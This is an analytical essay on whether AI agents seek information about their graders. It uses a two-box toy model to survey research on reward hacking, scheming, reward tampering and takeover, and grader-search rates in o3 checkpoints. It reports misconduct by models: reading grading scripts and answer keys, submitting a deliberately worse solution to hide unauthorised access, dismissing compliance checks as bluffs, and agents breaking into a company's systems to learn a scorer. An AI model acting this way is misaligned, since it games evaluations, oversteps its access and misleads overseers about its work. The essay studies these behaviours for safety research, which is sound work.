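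*Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler, 2016) combined a task reward with a bonus for gathering information. The agents uncovered an image a few pixels at a time, to find a digit among clutter or to decide whether a person was wearing a hat. Each time an agent uncovered pixels, it received a bonus equal to the improvement in its predictions about the whole image. Agents trained with this bonus did better at the task than agents trained without it. The bonus applies only to information the agent asks for, so what an agent learns for free when the box opens would not compete with what it learns from the lamp. But every task required search, so the experiments could not show whether the agents valued information for itself or only for its use in the task.

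*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes agents whose only objective is to gain information. Such agents would still seek information if the only drawback were a smaller reward.

With some other bonuses, an agent would leave the lamp off. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, most of the agents value only information about which action is best, and case B offers no such information. *Value of Information* (2026), which proposes a method for deciding when a language-model agent should ask its user a question, argues that measuring information gain alone ignores what is at stake. It instead scores a question by its value of information, so news of a settled outcome scores zero. A bonus for learning how the environment works would also stop rewarding the agent for turning on the lamp, since the agent soon knows everything about the lamp except which colour comes next.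 A bonus for surprise would keep rewarding it, because the colour is a fresh coin toss in every episode.

### Habits from tasks where looking helped

The causes described so far all require a special learning rule, an unusual memory or an added reward. A simpler possibility is that the agent learned during ordinary training to look in tasks like case A, where looking increases its reward, and keeps looking in case B.

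Suppose a fraction $f$ of the training tasks are case A and the rest are case B, and the agent must decide whether to look at the lamp before it knows which case it is in. The lamp is worth 5 in case A and nothing in case B, so looking gains $5f - c$ on average. With $c = 1$, the agent should look whenever more than a fifth of its tasks are case A. It then gives up reward for useless information in up to four tasks out of five, but it would lose more by never looking. Bromberg-Martin and Monosov's suggestion about animals has the same logic, with nature in place of the training tasks.

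If the agent can tell the cases apart and has trained on both, it will learn to look only in case A. If it has trained only on case A, it has had no reason to learn to notice when its box is already fixed, so its behaviour in case B depends on how its network generalises. If it looks in case B too, it won't learn to stop after training ends, however much reward it loses, because its parameters no longer change.

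More training on case B should remove it, though perhaps slowly. In a simple policy where a logistic function of one parameter sets the probability $p$ of looking, the pressure against looking is $c\,p(1-p)$. For $c = 1$, this is 0.25 when the agent looks half the time and only about 0.01 when it looks 99% of the time, because the agent almost never tries not looking.

An agent can also keep a habit it learned from a designer's bonus, because the policy keeps the parameters that the bonus helped to shape even after the training program stops giving the bonus.

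The model that Ding and colleagues trained to read data files had a similar habit of testing first, whatever the price. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) suggests a mistake that could sustain such a habit. A model answering a medical question should stop asking once no missing fact could change the answer, but it may instead go by how many relevant facts it has collected. It would then keep asking after the answer was settled, as trainee doctors tend to, or stop too early when it had many facts but lacked the decisive one. In case B, every fact about the box is relevant and none can change anything, so a model with this bias might well buy the lamp.

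However, an agent may look for information and then not use it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) planted solutions in the environments of language-model agents. The agents found the solutions but consistently failed to use them, and fine-tuning on a narrow set of tasks made them ignore such discoveries even more. They looked things up to get what they expected, and did not change their plans when they found something else. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that such agents should not count as curious, because they vary their outputs at random and don't maintain a model of their surroundings that they try to improve. These findings leave open the possibility that an agent would pay for the lamp out of habit, without curiosity, and then ignore the colour.

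### Imitation of people who want to know

A language model may also have learned this preference from human writing, before it received any reward. People often write about refreshing the page for exam results or not being able to bear the suspense, so a model asked to choose between early and late news may simply choose as a person would. Reinforcement learning would not have created this preference, but it might not remove it either, since few training tasks penalize a model for seeking useless news.

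The closest evidence is in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which tested 20 language models for 30 human biases in business scenarios, including information bias, the tendency to seek information that cannot affect the decision. Each test has two versions that differ in one respect, and the score is the difference between the model's two answers divided by the larger one. For example, answers of 7 and 3 on a seven-point scale score 0.57.

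That is also the 20 models' average score for information bias, the highest positive average of all the biases. Every model scored above zero, from 0.29 for a small Llama model to 0.70 for several larger ones, while a program that answered at random scored −0.01. But the models only stated how much they needed more information. They didn't have to give up anything to get it, and the information wasn't about a reward. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

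It is also unclear whether such biases come from imitation. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave models and people repeated choices with feedback. Both gave too little weight to rare events on average, but the models, unlike the people, did so because they reacted strongly to the latest outcomes. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes models as consistent, outcome-driven choosers that do not replicate human decision-making, and a model like that should leave the lamp off.

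People also don't show one clear pattern for models to copy. *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?* (2024), an economics paper, describes the experimental evidence on whether people prefer to resolve uncertainty early or late as inconclusive. It suggests that people may prefer to know early when the possible outcomes are good and late when they could be very bad. If models imitate people, they should also shift towards finding out late when the boxes hold losses.

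### What a direct test would need

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of case B, such as a choice between early and late news, on a deep reinforcement learning agent or a language model, though work on another subject could include one.

The arithmetic above suggests how to test for each cause. The agent must give up some reward to see the lamp, because a correct learner is indifferent to a free one. An agent that gives up more for the 80% lamp than for the perfect one probably learns unequally from good and bad surprises, since none of the other causes favours the noisier signal. An agent should give up more when the wait is longer if it is penalised for uncertainty at every step, or if it tends to lose track of uncertain rewards. A habit from earlier tasks has no obvious reason to depend on the wait, and it should fade if the agent keeps training on case B and has to give up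 reward for the lamp. A preference caused by a bonus would last as long as the program kept giving the bonus.

For language models, experimenters could borrow the design of *Mimicry without understanding* (2026). In that study, models read that most people in an experiment had accepted certain lotteries, or that most had rejected them, and then chose among the same lotteries themselves. To measure how much a model follows the majority, experimenters could tell it that most people wanted early news, or that most preferred to wait. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' choices between economic options changed with how the options were presented, so a preference for early news would mean little unless the model kept it when the options were reworded and reordered.

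Promising a model 10 points in a prompt also differs from giving it 10 points of reward in training. The prompt tests what the model has already learned from text and earlier training. Only repeated episodes with real updates can show whether reinforcement learning creates the preference. An experimenter could do both with one model by first offering it the lamp in a prompt, then training it on case B with $c$ deducted from its reward and measuring how quickly it stops looking.

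## When training would favour agents that learn how they are scored

In case C, the task description correctly identifies the box with the prize, but a judge scores the agent from a sheet that names that box only 80% of the time. An agent that follows the task description scores 8 on average, while one that reads the sheet and opens the named box always scores 10. An agent that wants the highest score should therefore read the sheet whenever it has to give up less than 2 points to do so ($c < 2$). An agent that only wants the prize already knows where it is, so it should give up nothing to read the sheet.

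### Why an accurate grader can also be worth reading

Correcting the sheet would remove the incentive in case C, but not in general. Suppose the sheet always names the box that holds the prize, but the agent now has to work out where the prize is, as a student would with a maths problem. It gets this right 60% of the time and otherwise scores nothing. It averages 6 without the sheet and 10 with it, so reading the sheet raises its average score by 4, twice as much as when the sheet was faulty.

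One formula covers both versions. Let $k$ be the probability that the agent's own answer is right, and $m$ the probability that the sheet names the prize's box. If the two err independently, the sheet is worth

$$V = 10\,[\,k(1-m) + (1-k)\,m\,]$$

to an agent that wants the score. The bracket is the probability that the agent's own answer differs from the sheet. (The formula assumes that the two agree at least half the time.) An agent that wants the prize gains only if the sheet is right more often than its own answer.

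| | Value to an agent that wants the score | Value to an agent that wants the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Agent knows the box, sheet right 80% | 2 | 0 |
| Agent right 60%, sheet always right | 4 | 4 |
| Agent right 60%, sheet right 80% | 4.4 | 2 |
| Agent knows the box, sheet always right | 0 | 0 |

An answer key that is always right is equally useful to an agent that wants a high score and an agent that wants the right answer. So an agent that reads the key to a hard problem may simply want the right answer. If the developers set the problem to see whether the agent could solve it, reading the key is still reward hacking, and an intent-aligned agent that knew their purpose would not read it.

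The incentive shrinks as the agent gets better at the task. At 90% accuracy, a perfect sheet is worth only 1. But in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) expect that rewarding only the intended behaviour will become harder as AI companies train on more difficult tasks. In the formula, the sheet is worth more to an agent that wants the score when either the agent or the grader is less reliable.

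### What training needs in order to reinforce looking

Suppose the policy reads the sheet with probability $p$. After reading, it follows the sheet with probability $u$ and otherwise opens the box it would have opened anyway. Its average reward is

$$J = 10 - V + p\,(uV - c).$$

Training makes the policy read the sheet more often if $uV > c$. For example, if $c = 1$ and the sheet is worth $V = 2$, the policy has to follow the sheet more than half the time ($u > 1/2$). If the sheet is worth 4, following it more than a quarter of the time is enough.

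Since a language model can already understand a sheet written in words, $u$ may be close to 1 from the start. But training can reinforce reading only if the model sometimes reads. A policy that reads once in 10,000 episodes on average has about a 90% chance of never reading in 1,000 episodes, which leaves training nothing to reinforce. A policy that reads once in 100 episodes will probably read about ten times, and it will tend to score better than usual when it does.

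Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models never learn some kinds of reward hacking that would have raised their reward, because they never try them during training. A model that loses reward for a trick a few times early in training may also stop trying it, and so never discover a subtler version that would have gone unnoticed.

The agent also needs access to the grader, or some way to infer what the grader rewards. Even if the sheet is locked away, the agent can still try to guess which box it names from what it knows about judges. If the guess is right 90% of the time, the agent averages 9 in the original case C instead of 8. Guessing requires no effort beyond thinking.

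As with the lamp, training keeps reinforcing an agent for checking how it is scored only if what the grader rewards varies between tasks in ways the agent can't otherwise predict. A language model that pads its answers because the reward model favours length may have learned a fixed quirk, which it can exploit without checking.

Developers can discourage reading by penalising it when they notice it. If they catch a fraction $d$ of readings and give those episodes a score of zero, the average score from reading, less its cost, is $10(1-d) - c$. Even if $c = 0$, reading has no advantage once they catch 20% of readings in the original case C. When the agent has to work out the prize's location and succeeds 60% of the time, they have to catch 40%. Harder tasks therefore require better monitoring. Penalties also teach the agent to avoid detection if it can find a way to read the sheet that the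 developers miss.

### An agent that doesn't know what its reward depends on

In case C the agent knows that the sheet determines its score. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent without this knowledge would run experiments to get it.

Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and a program reads the number from the picture and gives it to the agent as reward. The agent could explain its past rewards with what Cohen calls the distal model, in which reward is the number on the box, or with the proximal model, in which reward is the number the camera records. The two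 numbers have always matched, so both models fit the agent's experience equally well.

The argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen supports this assumption by arguing that some valuable tasks require this ability. For example, an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each, does well only if it soon guesses what earns points in each game, tests the guess, and uses what it has learned in its remaining plays.

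Turner argues that trained policies need not represent reward. A policy might want to win at chess and have no hypotheses about reward. Cohen thinks this disagreement is partly about words, since he would describe the same policy as convinced that reward comes from winning. His main point is that an agent that learns its goal as it goes has to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about that goal, and it can interfere with that observation. This is a good reply for agents that keep seeing a score, but a weaker one for policies that see no score after training. Cohen expects such policies to be of limited use in some settings.

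The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes paying for a test when the answer is worth the price. Let $q$ be the probability it assigns to the proximal model, $g$ the extra reward per task it could get by exploiting that model if it is true, and $N$ the number of tasks left. A conclusive test at price $c$ is worthwhile if

$$q\,g\,N > c.$$

With $g = 4$ and $c = 10$, an agent that gives the proximal model a 1% probability should run the test if it has more than 250 tasks left. Cohen's example is an agent that thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. With the same $g$, the test would be worth about 0.00000002 to that agent.

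Cohen says he has designed an agent for which this premise fails, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it. He also describes a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst prediction among the models that fit its experience reasonably well. For any unfamiliar action, at least one of these models will predict a bad result, so the agent would tend to avoid novel experiments.

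An agent that already wants something else may also have a reason to refuse reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that an intelligent agent that cares about putting trash away would leave its own reward button alone, because it would foresee that pressing the button would train it to care about the button instead. This is a stronger reason to avoid pressing the button than to avoid learning about it. The essay quotes Quintin Pope as saying that such an agent would probably want control over the button, to prevent changes to its values that it doesn't endorse. It would then need to know how the button works.

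Another premise is that the agent doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible from the start. Cohen accepts that this fails for a chess program, because the distal model ("winning earns reward") is much simpler than a proximal model that includes planet Earth and a computer there that evaluates chess games. But an agent that needs to understand computers and cameras for its work can represent the proximal model with little extra complexity.

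One interviewer suggested sometimes covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could add this exception to its proximal model, under which reward would then be whatever the camera sees unless somebody has marked it as false. He thought enough exceptions might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and that this was worth investigating.

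The test also has to be possible without giving up much reward. For example, the agent could hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would then match the number on the paper, which would refute the distal model. Cohen thinks a brilliant agent can usually devise a test that sacrifices little reward, though an agent that cares only about its next few rewards may find that even a short experiment sacrifices too much. A language-model agent that can open its scoring script may learn what its reward depends on by reading it, without interfering with anything.

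Cohen's last two premises are that some available course of action would let the agent take over the world, and that a more capable agent would beat people who tried to stop it. He thinks a long-term planner would need to go that far because people would shut it down if it merely tampered with the camera. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) had already described an incentive for an agent to gain power in order to intervene in its own reward. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion depends on those last two premises, but an agent could investigate its reward even if both were false.

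### Does training select for agents that want reward?

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. He doubts that training generally produces such agents. Selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours agents that seek goals or red objects as much as agents that seek reward. In the box example, when the sheet is always right, training equally favours agents that want the prize, agents that want to open the named box and agents that want the score.

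Turner also argues that agents are unlikely to start out with thoughts about reward that training could then strengthen. An agent that puts trash away in a blue room could think "this will lead to the wall being blue", but nobody expects training to produce an agent that cares about blue walls. He accepts that agents may come to value reward as a secondary aim, as he thinks some people do.

Turner's comparison with evolution is harder to dismiss. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but most people don't make that their main aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can select only on what has actually happened. It has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. In Cohen's view, a training algorithm with a model of the world could test policies in imagined situations and quickly discard those that score badly. This is a prediction about future algorithms,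 so it doesn't rebut Turner's point that selecting for something need not produce agents that want it.

Mallen and Shlegeris try to explain which motivations training favours without assuming that reward becomes the goal. In their model, a motivation gains influence if the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. If some tests are wrong, an agent that wants to pass only the correct ones gets less reward than one that wants to pass them all, so training favours the second agent even if the developers wanted the first.

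An agent could earn the maximum reward in this example with any of several kinds of motivation. It could want reward itself, or want a later outcome that depends on how training turns out. It could also have a set of narrower motivations, such as passing tests when there are tests and scoring well with the reward model when there is one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no extra reasoning about how to achieve something else.

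Whether training favours agents that learn how they are scored depends largely on how varied the training is. Suppose an agent trains on a hundred kinds of task, each with its own quirk in the scoring. It could learn a hundred separate habits, or it could learn to find out what earns reward and do that. On a new kind of task, none of the habits may fit, but the general strategy still works, so training strengthens it. Mallen and Shlegeris make this argument but add that a few narrow motivations could be enough if developers use only a handful of ways to calculate reward. Turner comes close to agreeing. He writes that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward while reinforcing each narrower skill only in its own setting, but adds that such training selects equally hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

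Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to produce whatever motivation earns the most reward. What a model learned from text still influences it, and narrow habits may have an advantage because they require less reasoning. Developers also test models before release, and a model that wants reward may reveal this in an "honest test", where developers credibly offer it high reward for doing something harmful. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change what it wants.

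### Wanting reward for its own sake or for something else

A terminal reward-seeker wants a high score for its own sake, while an instrumental reward-seeker wants one because it helps achieve another aim, such as keeping its current goals or gaining influence later. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both, because both act on what they believe the grader rewards while being graded.

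*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) is mainly about the instrumental kind. Carlsmith calls an AI a "training-gamer" if it understands its training process and tries to score well in it. A "schemer" is a training-gamer that does this to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith is concerned mainly because a very wide range of goals would lead an AI to do well in training if doing well helps it gain power. Training could produce one of these goals by chance and reinforce it, or turn another kind of model into a schemer because that is an easy way to improve the model's performance.

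Carlsmith also gives reasons why training might not favour schemers. A schemer has to work out repeatedly why good performance serves its distant goal, and this extra reasoning may lower its score. Training may also keep changing the goal the schemer is trying to protect, so the strategy may fail. Before a model understands its training, training will select against any goal that makes it give up reward. Carlsmith's personal estimate of the probability of scheming is about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than humans, and has been trained with standard methods on varied, long tasks. This estimate doesn't include models that want reward for its own sake. The claim that very many goals lead to scheming is weak evidence by itself. A reader of Mallen and Shlegeris's essay objected that counting possible goals means little without knowing which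 ones neural networks tend to learn.

Both kinds of reward-seeker want to know which box is named on the sheet. An instrumental reward-seeker also wants to know whether anyone will use the score to change or deploy it, because the score is useless to it otherwise. If it prefers the other box for reasons unrelated to the score, it can open that one once it learns that nobody will use the score. It may also avoid reading the sheet if it suspects that developers are watching for this, even when reading would raise its score on the current task. A terminal reward-seeker would read the sheet unless that lowered its expected score.

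The distinction may not last through training. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that if a schemer only ever has to get reward, its other motivations may fade from lack of use and leave it wanting reward for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns of the opposite change after deployment, in which systems with limited, selfish aims develop long-term ones that they share with other copies. It attributes the near-term risk to systems that try to perform well only in ways that people can check, which makes it useful for them to know what people will check.

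### How looking can become a habit on either view

On Turner's view, an agent can learn to look for its grader without wanting reward. Suppose a language model opens a file of tests while exploring a folder, writes code that passes them and gets a high score. The training update strengthens the computations that led the model to open the file, as in Turner's example of the trash-collecting robot. After many such episodes, the model may look for test files whenever it starts to write code, without representing reward or a grader.

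On the selection view, the model opens the file because it believes this will help it score well, and training strengthens that motivation. The formula for $J$ gives the same pressure towards reading, $uV - c$, whether the policy reads to raise its score, to find the right answer, or because it reads every file in the folder.

Mallen and Shlegeris also suggest that when an agent loses reward for refusing to write a test's expected output directly into its program, training might make it believe that the developers want such code, rather than make it want to cheat. In case C, an agent could similarly come to believe that whoever set the task really wants the named box opened, and read the sheet to please them. Convincing this agent that they want the prize should then change which box it opens, whereas an agent that wants the score would keep opening the named box.

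These agents would also behave differently if the judge announced that the old sheet no longer counted and that a new one was in another room. An agent that reads the old sheet purely from habit would probably keep reading it. One that wants the score would go to the other room if getting there was easy enough. One that wants the prize would keep using the old sheet if it was still the better guide to where the prize was.

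## Whether language models search for their grader and what they give up to do so

A coding agent usually works in a sandbox, a closed-off computer on which it can open files and run commands. If developers leave the grading script there, the agent can read it with a single command, so what it gives up to look, $c$, is close to zero. Researchers have therefore learned much more about how often language models look than about what they would give up to do so.

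### Searches by o3 checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues counted how often an early and a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 searched for grading scripts, rubrics or answer keys. Both checkpoints came from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The researchers kept only the transcripts in which the model could run commands, and had a second language model label whether o3 considered searching and whether it did.

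On five tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, with 507 transcripts per checkpoint, o3 searched in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. The late checkpoint searched more often than the early one. The other suite had 13 tests for scheming, with about 16,400 transcripts from the early checkpoint and 19,500 from the late one. For these, the researchers say only that the rate of searching was non-trivial at both checkpoints. They report that across the two suites, the models often considered such searches and sometimes carried them out.

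The first suite gave o3 more to find. One test hid a grading script in the workspace, and some versions hinted at its location. Another filled the workspace with documents in which the user, the grader and the company's leadership wanted different things. A model that reads whatever is in its folder would come across the grader in either test. Højmark and colleagues say o3 searched if it set out to find the grader, or if it noticed the grader while exploring and then opened it. They caution that searching alone doesn't establish an intent to cheat.

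Other signs of reward-seeking in the first suite didn't clearly increase with training. The checkpoints wrote that they were trying to satisfy a grader in 30–32% of transcripts, and their final actions mainly served a grader in 39–42%. So the late checkpoint looked for the grader more often but, by these labels, didn't act to serve it more often. The labels are noisy, and Højmark and colleagues call the overall picture inconclusive.

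In one hand-picked example, a checkpoint discovered that a hidden script checked for a certain way of parsing text. The checkpoint added that parsing to its code, even though it had nothing to do with the task.

### Reasoning about graders

Searches for an assumed grader increased during o3's capability training, as part of a broader rise in metagaming. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario, such as whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its code. It became more common both on alignment tests and on OpenAI's internal tests of hard engineering problems.

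The share of samples containing the specific remark that the task looks like a test of alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment tests but stayed at zero on the engineering tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the overall increase, because metagaming also rose steadily in a test where the length of o3's reasoning hardly changed.

Successful reward hacking remained very rare during this part of the training, as far as the researchers could observe. If so, successful cheating probably doesn't explain why thinking about graders became more common. Such thinking may have helped the model in legitimate ways, for instance by reminding it to handle unusual inputs that a hidden test might include.

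OpenAI then gave o3 safety training before releasing it. The effect on metagaming varied greatly between tests:

| | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Records the model has a motive to falsify | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

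In a third test, which asks the model to fix unfixable software, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The large drop in the test about falsifying records could mean that o3 learned to be honest for good reasons, or that it learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working on a way to tell these two explanations apart.

Metagaming seems to be much rarer in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. These figures exclude any cases that the first automatic filter didn't flag.

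### Awareness that models don't put into words

Anthropic has looked for thoughts about graders inside its models as well as in what they write. According to Højmark and colleagues, the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's public report on the model's testing, describes a monitor that reads the network's internal activity. The monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

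The card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model's internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell.

The details are less alarming than this sounds. A reader of Højmark and colleagues' post about their paper quoted several passages from the Fable 5 card. Most of the time, the awareness appeared to be a passive belief that somebody would grade the work, though in some cases the model seemed to be acting to satisfy the grader. Suppressing the awareness mainly removed habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and did not cause serious misbehaviour. The representations were less active in deployment than during training.

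Højmark and colleagues describe these as results about awareness, not direct measurements of reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary for OpenAI's research blog. A model can know that its work will be graded without searching for the grading criteria.

### Hidden tests and GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can have to do more than open a file to learn about its grader. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In some tasks, Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness, the software that lets a model take actions.

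METR counts any exploitation of bugs in the test environment, and any strategy the task disallows, as cheating. The cheating rate therefore includes shortcuts unrelated to learning about the grader, so it isn't comparable with o3's search rates.

The evaluation also doesn't show how much Sol would have sacrificed, because the effect of cheating on its result depended on how METR counted it. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that METR's estimate of the length of task Sol could complete was lower if it counted the cheating attempts as failures. If it counted them as successes, the estimate went beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

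A model may also accept a lower score to hide what it has learned. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model already had the answers, so it gave up some of its score to conceal this rather than to find them.

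### Effort, risk and reward as prices

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a follow-up to Schoen and Nitishinskaya's work, describes a task in which o3 has to give a number. A hint in the prompt indicates that an odd number will earn reward, which conflicts with the instructions. A late checkpoint of o3 followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released model. It also did so when the hint referred to a "score" or "grade", but not a "cost" or "loss".

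The researchers then wrote the hint in a programming language that is notoriously hard to read. The late checkpoint worked out the hint's meaning by reasoning alone and followed it. This took considerable effort, but the model gave something up only if it had something else to spend that effort on or lost reward for reasoning too long, and the experiment doesn't show either.

A threat of being caught is closer to a real penalty. The researchers told the model that a certain percentage of responses would be checked for compliance with the user's instructions. The late checkpoint responded somewhat to this percentage, but it sometimes followed the hint even when a check was almost certain, or after reading that a human would review its reasoning if it disobeyed. In its reasoning it often decided that the threat was a bluff, so experimenters can't assume that a model expects a penalty just because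 they announced one.

Training can make a model give up reward to search. *Search R1 does the model actually learn to search* (2026) tested this mechanism in language models that learn to query a search tool, though the searches weren't about graders. When the tool returned random results, searching lowered reward, and every model stopped searching within about 150 training steps. When the tool returned nothing, searching was useless but didn't affect reward, and models trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, came to search three or four times. Training seems to remove useless searches quickly if they lower reward, but may not remove them at all otherwise.

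### Agents that risked their own tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some agents risked failing their own tasks so that a larger group could learn how the automatic scorer worked. Other agents avoided information that they believed would disqualify them. The agents seemed to have broken in mainly to understand the scorer, and less to steal answers.

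The agents often risked less than it appears. Unintended faults in the test made many agents' tasks impossible. An agent with a 2% chance of completing a task worth 10 gives up only 0.2 on average by risking the whole task. Some agents believed they had already disqualified themselves, and others had little of their budget left. Agents that organised the work looked for volunteers with little left to lose and sometimes pressured them.

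The benefit also went mostly to others. An agent whose run ended during an experiment couldn't use the result, but the rest of the group could. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the wider effort because they thought it would be broadly useful and were inclined to help their peers. This differs from an agent giving up part of its own reward to learn how to get more. It also differs from the monkeys' preference for early news, because somebody could still use what the agents learned.

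The agents that avoided information may be better evidence that beliefs about a grader guided behaviour. They thought the scorer would check whether they had obtained the answer in the intended way, but OpenAI had not implemented that check, so they gave up a higher score by avoiding the answer. People who avoid medical tests may fear the news itself, whereas these agents expected the scorer to penalise them for having seen the answer. Good's theorem assumes that looking carries no penalty, so it doesn't apply to an agent that expects one, even if looking takes no effort.

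The agents reasoned about disqualification, and many were looking for ways to fool the scorer at the same time, which suggests that they cared about the score. Avoiding the information would not suggest this on its own, because an agent that only wanted to follow the rules would have avoided it too. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, so their findings are stronger evidence of which kinds of behaviour occurred than of how common each was.

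### Four reasons to read the sheet

Since a search doesn't show what the agent was trying to achieve, at least four kinds of agent could be behind one:

- one that wants a high score;
- one that wants to do what the user wants, and reads the tests to find out what that is;
- one that looks because training strengthened the habit of looking;
- one that values information for its own sake.

The two-box example can separate them. Suppose the user wants the box with the prize but describes it vaguely, so the agent picks the right box only 60% of the time on its own. The judge's sheet lists the right box 80% of the time, and the judge gives 10 points for opening the box listed on the sheet.

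With these numbers and a prize worth 10, the agent that wants the score should give up at most 4.4 to read the sheet, and the one that wants to help the user should give up at most 2.

These limits apply only if the agent cares about what it loses, so an experimenter should try both deducting points from the agent's score and shrinking the user's prize. If the agent stops reading the sheet when doing so lowers its score but not when it shrinks the prize, it probably wants the score. The opposite pattern would suggest that it wants to help the user.

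An agent with a trained habit may keep reading no matter how much it has to give up, unless its training included such tradeoffs and taught it to respond to them. It should stop if training continues and reading lowers its reward, as the models with the random search tool did. An agent that values information for its own sake also has a limit, $b$, on how much it will give up to read the sheet. That limit depends on how much the agent likes to know, not on how useful the sheet is.

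**Offering the sheet after the choice.** In this version, the agent chooses a box first and can then read the sheet before the judge announces the score. The agent that wants the score and the agent that wants to help the user can no longer use the sheet, so they should give up nothing to read it. The agent that values information for its own sake should still give up as much as $b$. The agent with the habit may read the sheet if the situation looks enough like the ones in its training.

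The experimenter has to make clear that no later task will use the same judge or user. Otherwise, an agent that wants a high score next time has a good reason to read the sheet now.

An agent could also have more than one of these motives. If it wants the score and also likes information, it should give up as much as $4.4 + b$ to see the sheet before choosing and as much as $b$ to see it afterwards. The difference shows how much it values the sheet as a guide to choosing.

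**Making the grader and the user disagree.** If the user's request is clear, this is case C again. Only the agent that wants the score has a reason to read the sheet, and only that agent follows the sheet if it contradicts the request.

This test reveals less about the other two agents. An agent that reads the sheet out of habit won't necessarily obey it, and an agent that likes information might read the sheet and then open whichever box the user asked for.

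The table gives the predictions for all four agents, assuming that reading reduces both the score and the prize by $c$.

| | Highest price before choosing, vague request | Highest price after choosing | Box it opens if the sheet contradicts a clear request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the score | 4.4 | 0 | The one on the sheet |
| Wants to help the user | 2 | 0 | The one the user asked for |
| Trained habit | No fixed limit | No fixed limit, if the situation looks familiar | Either |
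| Values information | $b$ | $b$ | Depends on its other aims |

### How the existing evidence fits

The best evidence about o3 comes from cases where the grader and the user disagree. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned o3 checkpoints on invented documents that gave the grader and the user opposite preferences, and the checkpoints often did what the grader preferred. In the toy environment, the late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even after reading that this would be misaligned and that nobody wanted it. An agent that looked for its grader only to learn what the user wants should not do this.

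However, the researchers supplied the information about the grader in both experiments. The same checkpoints also searched for graders in other tasks. The experiments don't establish that the same motive was at work there, though it's reasonable to suspect so. A checkpoint might instead open a grading script out of habit and only then start to reason about how to satisfy it.

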